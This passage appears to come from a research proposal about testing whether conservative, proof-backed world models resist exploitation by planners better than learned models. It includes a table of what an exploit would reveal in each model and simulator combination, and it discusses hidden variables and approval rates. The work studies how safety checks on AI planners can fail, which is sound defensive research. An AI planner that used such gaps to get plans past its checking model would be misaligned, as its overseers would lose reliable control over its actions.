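A conservative model should face the same planners in the same environments as a learned one. An exploit would then have a different meaning in each combination:

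| | Simulator has only the modelled variables | Second team has added a hidden variable |
|---|---|---|
| **Learned model** | The network mispredicts a known variable | The network mispredicts a known variable or lacks the hidden one |
| **Conservative model** | The proof, specification or checking software contains a mistake | The same kind of mistake, or the predicted range is too narrow to cover the hidden variable's effects |

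The conservative model with a hidden variable is the most informative combination, because proponents expect wide predictions and monitoring to protect against exploitation there and critics do not. In the closest existing comparison, Tian and colleagues tested a disagreement penalty on Wall, but they used only learned networks without a soundness proof.

The experimenters would also need to count the useful plans that each model approves. If the conservative model avoids every exploit but approves only 2% of the useful plans, critics and proponents might disagree about whether it passed, so they should agree on a minimum approval rate beforehand.

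Even this design has a limit, because the second team can plant only variables its members think of. They could ask engineers from other fields for suggestions, or draw on accident reports in which an overlooked variable surprised people who knew the system well.
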